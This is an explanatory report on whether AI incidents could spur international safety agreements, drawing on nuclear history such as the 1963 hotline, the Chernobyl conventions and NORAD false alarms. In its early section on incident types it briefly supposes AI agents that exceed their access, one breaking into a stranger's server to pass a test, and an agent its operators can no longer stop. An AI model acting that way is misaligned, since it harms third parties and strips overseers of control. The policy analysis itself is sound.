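# How misuse and malfunction of AI have led governments to cooperate on safety

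## What counts as an incident, as cooperation and as evidence of a link

International cooperation on AI safety consists of arrangements between governments that are meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. These range from summit statements to treaties, and sometimes include governments that compete hard in AI, above all the United States and China. Some came soon after a criminal or a state had used an AI system to do damage, or after a system had failed or done things nobody asked of it. Older technologies have a similar history. Some of the best-known nuclear safety agreements came within a year of an accident or a near miss.

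*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. It argues that a durable system may emerge only when a crisis makes doing nothing clearly worse politically than coordinating. Until then, according to the paper, the United States has no incentive to constrain an industry in which it hosts many of the largest companies.

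AI incidents may have led governments to cooperate on safety, but an agreement coming after an incident is weak evidence that the incident caused it. Both are frequent, so some agreements will follow incidents by coincidence. Judging a particular case requires a definition of an incident, a scale for cooperation (an inspection regime is a greater achievement than a communiqué) and a way to tell cause from coincidence.

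### Malicious use, malfunction and demonstration

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, provides a convenient division of AI harms. The governments that met at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, commissioned the series. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed, with full discretion over the content. The experts make no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*), which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about rules to use the same vocabulary.

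The experts sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, defines malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, and a malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists these examples of malicious use: deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio) for fraud or extortion, help with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from a sustainable-development institute, malfunctions cover two rather different problems, poor reliability and possible loss of control. The category includes both a chatbot that gives misleading information and an AI agent (a system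 that takes actions by itself over many steps, for example on a computer network) that its operators can no longer stop.

Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market or on human autonomy, matter less here because they build up without any single event that a government could be said to have responded to.

Harm from AI counts as malicious use if a person intended it and as a malfunction if nobody did, regardless of how much of the work the AI did. If a thief instructs an agent to empty a bank account, the case is malicious use even though the agent carried out every step. If a company asks its agent to pass a security test and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to do so, the case is a malfunction, even though no line of code was faulty. In a harder case, a company sells an image generator with weak filters and customers use it to humiliate people. This is malicious use because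 the customers intended the harm, but a regulator may reasonably put most of the blame on the company.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether an incident was intended. Attribution, or establishing which system, company or state caused an incident, can take weeks, and the victim may have to react before it is finished. A government whose power grid has just gone down may not know whether a rival did it deliberately or by mistake.

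A demonstration is a test, study or product release that shows a dangerous ability, such as a laboratory's report that its new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. It differs from both kinds of incident because the harm has not happened yet. Nobody has suffered a loss to complain about, and a sceptical minister can dismiss the result as marketing. A test becomes an incident when it affects systems outside the test environment. If the laboratory's model attacks a real company's computers during the exercise, it has caused an incident, regardless of what the experimenters intended.

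People who work on AI policy often call an event a "warning shot" if it falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger future danger credible to governments and the public. Both incidents and demonstrations can be warning shots. Because the term describes an event's effect on an audience, no one can confidently apply it on the day of the event.

### Five forms of cooperation

The forms below stand in rising order of cost, where cost means what a government gives up in secrecy and freedom of action.

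1. Joint statement. Governments declare a shared view and promise little that anyone could check. Large summits tend to end this way. Chatham House, in *Do AI summits work?* (2026), forecast in the week of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the meeting would probably fall short of any meaningful governance agreement, because the platform was too crowded.
2. Shared testing. Government bodies examine an AI model together or exchange methods and results. The usual participants are AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. A government that takes part reveals how much it knows and how much it does not.
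3. Notification channel. One government agrees on a line by which it will warn another of an incident. Warnings can be embarrassing, and they tell a rival something about the state of one's systems. The Cold War supplied the model: VCDNP's *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, lists notifications of activities that the other side might misread, along with dedicated communication links, among the measures that Washington and Moscow agreed. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026 is of this type.
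4. Common rules. Governments adopt the same requirements for companies or for their own armed forces, and so lose the option of being laxer than their competitors. Each still polices itself.
5. Binding treaty with verification. The parties take on a legal duty and let others check that they keep it, through inspectors, instruments or access to records.

A measure that ranks higher on this scale is not necessarily more useful. During a crisis, a staffed hotline may help more than a treaty. A measure's legal form can also be misleading. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, governments concluded a binding convention on early notification, but it belongs with the notification channels because it creates a duty to warn, though it is unusually firm for that group.

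### How an event turns into policy

Political scientists have studied the link between shocks and policy for about forty years, mostly within single countries. The standard account is John Kingdon's, from 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to make decisions exist independently and combine unpredictably.

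Kingdon reduced the elements to three streams that run through a political system at the same time. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something policymakers should address, which can happen after a major event or through public feedback on existing programmes. In the policy stream, officials, researchers and campaigners develop proposals, often for years and often without attention from others. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable mood coincide, making a large change possible. Somebody with a proposal ready is usually needed to use the window before it closes.

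If Kingdon is right, governments will normally respond to a shock by adopting a measure devised before it, because they have no time to invent one while the policy window is open. We should therefore expect to find an earlier draft of an agreement even where the incident mattered a great deal.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for crises and disasters but also for powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. His own definition, from the 1990s, covers an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates the harm on a place or a group of people, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. Most demonstrations can meet the harm condition, since revealing a possibility is enough. The timing condition is harder to apply to AI. If a company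 discovers that its system has misbehaved and doesn't disclose it for two months, the focusing event, if there is one, is the disclosure.

Birkland's evidence comes from disasters, including the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents compared in *After Disaster*. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, an article on natural disasters and industrial accidents, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which work to enlarge the issue while others try to contain it, so the event alone does not determine how it is understood. Birkland's 2018 paper urges caution about the appealing idea that a shock clears up ambiguity and speeds the adoption of policies that address the real problem. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes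 the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, as a massive global focusing event that came with a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation.

This research leaves two gaps when applied to international cooperation. Getting an issue onto the agenda falls far short of signing an agreement. An agreement between states also requires an opportunity to change policy in at least two political systems at once, and one of them may be blaming the other for the event.

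### Three tests of whether an incident caused an agreement

The simplest test of a link is whether the text of the agreement mentions the incident or the negotiators cite it as a reason. A citation is some evidence of a link, though politicians also attach well-known events to plans they already had. The lack of a citation is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because diplomats leave an incident out of a text when naming it would humiliate one of the parties, which is most likely between rivals. Private records and memoirs are often better evidence than preambles.

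The test of prior proposal is whether anyone had proposed the measure before the incident. If nobody had, the incident probably gave rise to it. If negotiators were about to sign anyway, the incident probably changed little beyond the date. Kingdon's account would predict an intermediate case, in which a proposal had existed for years without making progress. Judging the incident's effect then requires finding out what the obstacle was and whether the incident removed it.

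The most demanding test is comparison with similar incidents in other places or at other times. If a similar incident did not produce the measure, then an incident of that kind is not sufficient, and some other difference between the two cases must be part of the explanation. However, no two incidents are very similar, and a determined advocate can always find a difference that saves the favoured theory. The test is still useful because it requires looking at incidents that produced no measure, which people who collect success stories tend to forget.

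### The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963

The direct link between the White House and the Kremlin is a good case for trying out these tests because it is well documented and the popular story, that the Cuban missile crisis produced the hotline, is about half right. The crisis, in October 1962, was a confrontation between two states over Soviet missiles in Cuba. It was not a malfunction or an act of misuse as defined above, so the case illustrates the method but is little evidence about AI incidents.

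The Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly Washington and Moscow communicated. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that American officials needed more than 12 hours to process a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes President Kennedy and his advisers trying to reconcile contradictory letters from Khrushchev and guessing at Moscow's intentions. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct teletype connection, which began operating on 30 August.

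The evidence from citation is mixed. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) does not mention Cuba. It provides for a link "for use in time of emergency" and specifies the circuits, printers and encoding equipment. Kennedy (1963), in his statement on the day of signature, cited the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation", also without naming the crisis. But Miller reports that Moscow's acceptance of the idea, on 5 April 1963, surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to Cuba. Miller relies here on the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. Willrich was well placed to form a view, but his account is an American interpretation of Soviet motives.

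The idea of a hotline clearly predates the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) dates it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Gorkin put it to both Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both were interested. In April 1962 the United States formally proposed rapid communications between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty. The Soviet Union followed with a similar written provision that summer, at least three months before the crisis. Simon and Simon date the Soviet provision to June, while *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, dates it to 16 July.

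The two governments had not agreed, probably because the Soviet provision was, according to FAS, inseparable from the rest of Moscow's programme for general and complete disarmament, which had no prospect of success. On 12 December 1962, two months after the crisis, the United States submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war and said that governments could take up its measures as a group or separately. A United Nations record of the talks lists the paper among "collateral" measures, those on which agreement was possible ahead of general disarmament. Four months later the Soviet Union accepted the link as a separate measure.

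The Berlin crisis of 1961 was another dangerous confrontation between the same two governments. Simon and Simon write that it drew the State Department's attention back to the idea of a link. The United States formally proposed one within a year, but no agreement followed, so a superpower crisis was evidently not enough by itself. The Cuban crisis may have led to an agreement because the leaders themselves had come close to nuclear war while waiting for each other's messages, or because Washington afterwards offered the link on its own rather than as part of a package. These explanations are hard to separate, since the crisis may well have prompted the new offer.

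The Cuban missile crisis very probably removed the obstacle to agreeing on a hotline, though it does not seem to have been the source of the idea. Without the crisis, the two governments might have signed a similar agreement some years later, or they might have kept tying the hotline to disarmament plans that neither expected to carry out.

The agreement was also narrow. It obliges each government to keep the line working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It does not oblige either government to send messages or to make them truthful, and it does not limit any weapons. The line could therefore go unused in a crisis, as it did in 1967. Simon and Simon found that no messages were sent from 12 May to 4 June, as tension built towards Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, which had Soviet backing. Once the fighting started, the two leaders exchanged 19 messages in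 six days. FAS credits the link with preventing a misunderstanding about the movements of the American fleet. Miller is more critical of the exchanges, and notes that on the morning of 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action and President Johnson responded by ordering the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

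## Why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not

People who write about AI governance often cite the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. It was a malfunction, which makes it a closer parallel to an AI incident than the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after the explosion, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two binding treaties. Serious reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 led to no treaty. The negotiating records suggest that Chernobyl mattered a great deal, but that much of the treaties' text existed before the accident and that governments promised each other little.

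### Five months in 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, measured abnormally high radiation that did not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government acknowledged an accident only after Sweden pressed it, and then played down the severity. Fallout had meanwhile spread from Belarus and Ukraine to Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 in later years.

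Australia proposed agreements on notification and emergency assistance in early May. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. A week later the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both superpowers belonged, decided to have two agreements drafted. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both texts by consensus.

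Soviet specialists gave their first full account of the accident in Vienna on 25 August, ten days after the drafting had ended. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the conventions on 26 September. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the United Nations General Assembly that autumn that some 60 states had signed. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

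### What the two conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be one that may cross it, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states at risk what happened, when and where. It must follow up with what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, its own measurements and the protective steps it has taken. Each party must keep a contact point available at all times.

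The convention's main weakness is its threshold for notification. The Dutch expert pointed out in the final meeting that the state where the accident happens decides, at least at first, what counts as significant and how likely another state is to suffer. Switzerland had wanted to require governments to notify other states whenever they took measures to protect their own population from radiation. Its expert added that European countries had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. The Dutch accepted the text on the understanding that any accident serious enough for large protective measures at home would count, although the convention does not contain this rule. On that reading, the Soviet government would have had to warn its neighbours by 27 April, when it evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat.

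The hardest argument was over nuclear weapons. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including military reactors, and the Swiss expert called this the first time a multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities. Many delegations also wanted to include weapons accidents and weapons tests. The American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to them, which changed only at the very end of the four weeks. Under the compromise, article 3, states "may" give notice of other accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China each indicated that they would do so voluntarily. India's expert was not satisfied, and argued that if weapons accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear powers claimed, those powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object. France favoured full coverage but held that states implicitly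 kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security.

Nobody verifies compliance. A state can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins, and it can leave with a year's notice.

The assistance convention leaves even more to each government. Under the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a state that has had an accident may ask for help but does not have to. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Parties must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available.

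Most of the other articles settle who directs the foreign helpers, who pays them, and who is liable if they cause damage. These rules are useful because arguments over such matters could delay a rescue, but states can also opt out of the provisions on immunity and liability. Luxembourg's expert thought his government was very unlikely to sign, because a state that had caused an accident could send help to a victim and then charge for it.

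### What the IAEA had drafted before the accident

The IAEA Bulletin (1986) traces the idea of international agreements on nuclear accidents to a 1963 Nordic agreement on mutual emergency assistance. In 1967 the IAEA sent its members model texts for similar agreements as guidance. Some European neighbours later signed bilateral agreements, but there was no general treaty before Chernobyl.

Work resumed in 1982, when the IAEA's board asked for a study of mutual assistance. In a questionnaire that year, 44 of 56 countries said they might not be adequately prepared to deal with a major radiation accident alone, according to the GAO, the US congressional auditor. The work led to two sets of voluntary IAEA guidelines, *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*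 (1985). Soviet and American experts took part in the meeting that produced the second set.

In May 1986 the board told the drafters to take both documents into account, and a comparison shows that they did.

| Subject | Guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| When to warn | A release that may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same wording, as a legal duty |
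| What to report | Facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, measurements, protective measures | The same items, plus the cause and a forecast of the release |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day, with frequent tests | Available continuously; no duty to test |
| Confidentiality | Recipients should keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
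| Joint planning | Joint exercises, compatible emergency zones | Left to separate agreements |
| Control of foreign helpers | With the state that asked for help | The same |
| Cost of help | The state that asked pays, unless both agree otherwise | The helper may offer free help or ask for payment |
| Duty to help | None | None |

Argentina's expert complained, correctly, that the notification convention did not reflect all the recommendations of 1985. Those guidelines said that a neighbouring state should be told at once if a plant's emergency plan required alerting authorities outside the site and its emergency planning zone crossed the border. The drafters dropped this firmer trigger. It would not have helped Sweden, since no planning zone extends 1,000 kilometres, but it would have limited the discretion that worried the Dutch and the Swiss. The United States opposed Iran's proposal to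 mention advance emergency planning.

The IAEA's earlier work supplied the trigger for reporting, the list of facts to report and most of the structure of the assistance convention. The legal obligation was new. The reach was also wider, because the 1985 guidelines were meant for neighbouring states, while the convention applies between any two parties.

By the tests set out earlier, the case that Chernobyl caused this change is strong. Neither convention names the accident, and the preamble to the one on assistance cites the IAEA's guidelines instead. But Ireland's expert said that the force of the awakening after Chernobyl had led the negotiators to finish so quickly. The best evidence on prior proposals came from the American expert, who said that his government had made one in 1981 but that the international community had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the last few months.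 The accident made governments ready to act on an existing idea, much as the Cuban crisis had done for the hotline.

### Two accidents without a treaty

On 28 March 1979 a cooling malfunction, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which prompted changes at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls for human use.

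Other governments studied the Three Mile Island accident, and several reviewed their own plants. The IAEA re-examined its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 launched its Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of foreign experts who inspect a plant if its government invites them. No government seems to have pressed for a treaty in the first months. The United States could correct the failures at home, and it had not failed to warn a neighbouring country about an approaching radioactive cloud.

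Three Mile Island probably helped to produce the drafts that governments used for the 1986 treaties after Chernobyl. At the IAEA's General Conference in 1979, Austria's delegation said that the agency's work would be incomplete unless it paid more attention to the cross-border aspects of nuclear facilities. The American proposal came two years later, and the guidelines followed. The guidelines do not mention Three Mile Island, so the evidence for this connection is the timing.

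The Fukushima accident suggests that a severe disaster is not always enough to produce a treaty. Three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, and the accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear events. The IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed adding stricter design requirements to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on governments reviewing each other's reports. The parties could not agree, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

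One reason is probably that the easy treaties already existed. By 2011 states had a duty to warn each other and rules for sending help. They still lacked binding safety standards with outside inspection, which would have imposed real costs on countries with older reactors. Governments had also passed over this option in 1986. A text for the special session, which the IAEA (1986) printed, asked all states to consider binding standards for existing and new plants and mentioned that verification by IAEA staff was desirable, but the two conventions included neither.

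### How INPO became the model for WANO

Reactor operators also responded to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl themselves. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO wrote standards for running a plant, sent teams to inspect its members' plants and tracked their performance. Members could see how their plants compared, so a badly run plant embarrassed its managers in front of their peers. The companies also had a stake in each other's safety, because another accident at any one plant could have turned the public against all of them.

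After Chernobyl, an American or French utility could lose public support because of a mistake in the Soviet Union, where it had no influence. In 1989, operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. WANO adopted the main methods of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO): reviews by engineers from other plants, shared performance data and common standards.

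WANO falls outside the earlier scale of five forms because it is not cooperation between governments. It went further than the conventions in one respect, because its reviewers look at how people run a reactor before anything has gone wrong. But it lacked INPO's advantage of a single national regulator with power over every member.

### Which causes survive the comparison

Of the proposed causes, harm across borders best fits the three accidents. Three Mile Island caused almost no harm abroad. Chernobyl contaminated many countries at once, including some with no reactors of their own. The wind carried much of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific. In 1986, Luxembourg's expert explained why countries without reactors had an interest in nuclear safety. He said that his country had no nuclear plants, but that one of the largest in existence stood near its border.

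Harm across borders did not always lead to a treaty. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board, Kosmos 954, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid compensation, but the accident did not lead governments to conclude a general convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, probably because contamination in one remote region of one country did not put enough pressure on them.

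Everyone soon knew which plant had failed in all three accidents, so clear attribution does not explain why their outcomes differed. It may still be necessary for a treaty. In 1986 other countries could detect the radiation themselves, so Moscow had little to gain from denying the accident.

Chatham House credits the success after Chernobyl partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to a threat to life across borders that nobody could ignore. This is plausible, since either bloc would have been suspicious of a conference that the other convened alone. But the IAEA also existed in 1979 and 2011. In 1986, unlike in 1979, it had recent guidelines on exactly the problem that the accident exposed, and these probably explain why four weeks of drafting were enough. They do not explain why governments wanted a treaty, since the model texts of 1967 had been available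 for almost two decades.

Soviet openness contributed less to the treaties than is often thought. The initial secrecy did more to make the case for a duty to warn than any later openness, and the full account of the accident came after the experts had agreed on both texts. Openness did help at the final stage. In the IAEA record of the special session, Hungary's delegate thanked the Soviet government for its open and detailed presentations. Earlier, the negotiators needed the Soviet Union to be willing to accept an obligation, and it was willing from May. If Gorbachev had treated the proposals as a Western attack, the talks could easily have failed.

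The records also suggest that governments with reactors wanted to keep them, a motive that the usual list of causes omits. According to the IAEA, one delegate told the special session that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake. Italy's expert wanted international measures that would make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public, and Indonesia's hoped that the conventions would restore confidence in it. For these governments, promising to give warning was an easy way to protect an expensive industry. This motive may be as important as any other cause on the list, though governments presumably also had it in 1979, when public fear was mostly confined to fewer countries.

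### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident because radiation is easy to measure and hard to hide. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign company's network, the victim may not notice, or may attribute the break-in to an ordinary criminal. A government that wanted to keep such an incident secret would have a much better chance of succeeding than Moscow had.

A reactor also stays in one place, in a state that licenses it. People can copy an AI model and run it in several countries at once, so it may be unclear which government has the duty to warn. The 1986 convention avoids most of this problem by making each state responsible for facilities under its jurisdiction or control. For AI, the same wording could apply to the country of the developer, the user or the data centre.

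Negotiators in 1986 could not agree on a precise threshold for reporting nuclear accidents, even though they had units of radiation dose and decades of medical research. AI incidents have no common unit of measurement, so any channel for reporting them, including the one between the United States and China, has to rely on somebody's judgement of what is serious.

AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA as it was in 1986, when both main rivals had been members for almost thirty years and its staff had already worked on the relevant texts. A government could try to build one after an AI disaster, but that would take much longer than the 1986 process did.

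Secrecy may be the biggest difference between nuclear accidents and AI incidents. In 1986, the nuclear powers agreed to report reactor accidents but kept weapons out of the binding part of the deal. They could do this because a reactor accident usually reveals little about a country's warheads. But the same AI model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. If governments again exempted everything of military value from a duty to warn, they might exempt the incidents that other countries most need to hear about.

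## False alarms in nuclear warning systems and human control of weapons

In 1971, fifteen years before the Chernobyl conventions, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons. It also covers false alarms, malfunctions in which an automated system reports an attack that is not happening. False alarms are dangerous because a government with only minutes to decide may believe them.

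### The agreement of 1971

According to FAS, the agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the superpowers negotiated limits on their missiles. In early discussions alongside the main talks, both sides showed concern about accidental war. The delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the 1963 hotline. The two governments signed the resulting agreements on 30 September 1971.

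The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War gives each government three main duties. Each must maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons, though it decides for itself what is necessary. It must notify the other side immediately if a risk of nuclear war arises from an unexplained incident with a weapon, or from unidentified objects detected by its early-warning systems. It must also announce in advance any planned missile launch that would extend beyond its territory in the other's direction. The two governments use the hotline for urgent messages.

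No particular false alarm seems to have prompted the agreement, although there had been some. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, recounts how an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and reported a missile attack. FAS traces the agreement to a general worry that a technical fault or a human mistake could start a war. The negotiators were acting mostly on foresight, and SALT gave them a forum.

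In 1976 the two governments added a protocol on short, prearranged coded messages to speed up warnings. It took effect in March 1977. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) notes that the protocol may have been entirely secret until 2013.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft, ran its warning network on computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet missile attack got into the live warning displays. The simulated attack also appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him on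 board. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a night-time call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he meant to ring the president, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980.

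The United States does not appear to have told the Soviet Union about the November alarm. The American press reported it within two days, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then sent Carter a secret message. Secretary of State Vance's *Memorandum for the President* (1979) includes the text. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had informed Carter or the secretary of defence, because the world could come to the edge of war without American leaders knowing. He did not propose a new agreement or invoke the old one.

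The 1971 agreement would have been hard to invoke over the false alarm of November 1979. It required each country to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this created a risk of war. In 1979 there were arguably no objects, since the sensors had detected nothing and the attack existed only in a test program. American officers had also concluded within six minutes that the data were false, so the United States could say that no risk of war had arisen. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl later had the same weakness.

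The Carter administration treated Brezhnev's message mainly as propaganda. NATO was due to decide in December whether to station new American missiles in Western Europe. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) warned the allies that Moscow might use the alarm to weaken support for the plan. The American reply of 4 December called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this gratuitously insulting. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also asked whether Americans would not worry about a similar alert in the Soviet Union. Moscow answered that it had not meant to start a polemic. Within days Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and relations worsened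 further.

The next alarms came in June 1980. NORAD's computers continually sent out messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with a 2, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. On 3 June bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD kept the system running to find the fault. On 6 June the system produced almost the same data, and some crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

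Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told Carter to be prepared for another false alert. He argued that "human safeguards", meaning the officers who read the data, left no chance of an irretrievable step. The political scientist Scott Sagan considers this too optimistic, because the officers might have reacted differently if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

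The alarms led to repairs in the United States but no agreement with the Soviet Union. The United States could fix the faulty equipment alone, as it could after Three Mile Island. NORAD got a separate computer for tests, which it had requested before November 1979 but had not been given the money for. Engineers added checks on incoming warning messages. When the Soviet ambassador asked about the June alerts, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told him that human judgement would keep a false signal from starting a war.

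### The alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged false

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had the equipment checked, found no fault and could see no launch on the satellite picture. He reported a false alarm. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Petrov did so because he did not expect an attack out of the blue, or one with so few missiles, and he knew that the system was new and prone to errors. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds.

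Podvig thinks the common view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war somewhat exaggerates the danger. The alarm probably went up the chain of command automatically, and other officers would likely have recognised it as false. Had they believed it, they and the Soviet leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command at that stage, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. Soviet procedure then was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews, because almost no documents are available, but his account of the procedure makes the popular version hard to accept in full.

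The alarm remained secret until the early 1990s. (The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says the late 1990s, but Podvig cites a 1993 article in a Russian military journal.) Despite the secrecy, a commission investigated and reported to the Soviet minister of defence, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. But the National Park Service writes that the incident embarrassed Petrov's superiors and that he lost promotions because of it, which would not have encouraged other officers to report faults.

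When a country keeps an incident secret, others cannot learn from it. In January 1978, a Soviet commander in the Far East ran a radar station's combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. NORAD made much the same mistake 22 months later, in November 1979. If the Americans had known about the Soviet incident, they would have had a better argument for paying for a separate test computer. Brezhnev may not have known about it either when he demanded perfection from the Americans.

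### What produced the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

On 15 September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, connected by a secure line that is always open. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that close calls shaped the idea, including three from the autumn of 1983: the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner, Petrov's alarm, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise that Soviet officials feared might be cover for an attack. They argue that these and other incidents made both governments more aware of the risk.

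This is doubtful for the false alarms. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had led a working group that proposed the centres in an interim report in 1983, months before Petrov's alarm. The crises of that autumn may well have helped the two senators win support for their 1984 resolution, which urged President Reagan to negotiate. But Petrov's alarm cannot have contributed, because it was secret and nobody in the Senate knew of it. On the Soviet side, Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's adviser, who wrote that one leader's nervous breakdown could destroy the world. He was reacting to a tense exchange between the foreign ministers about the airliner.

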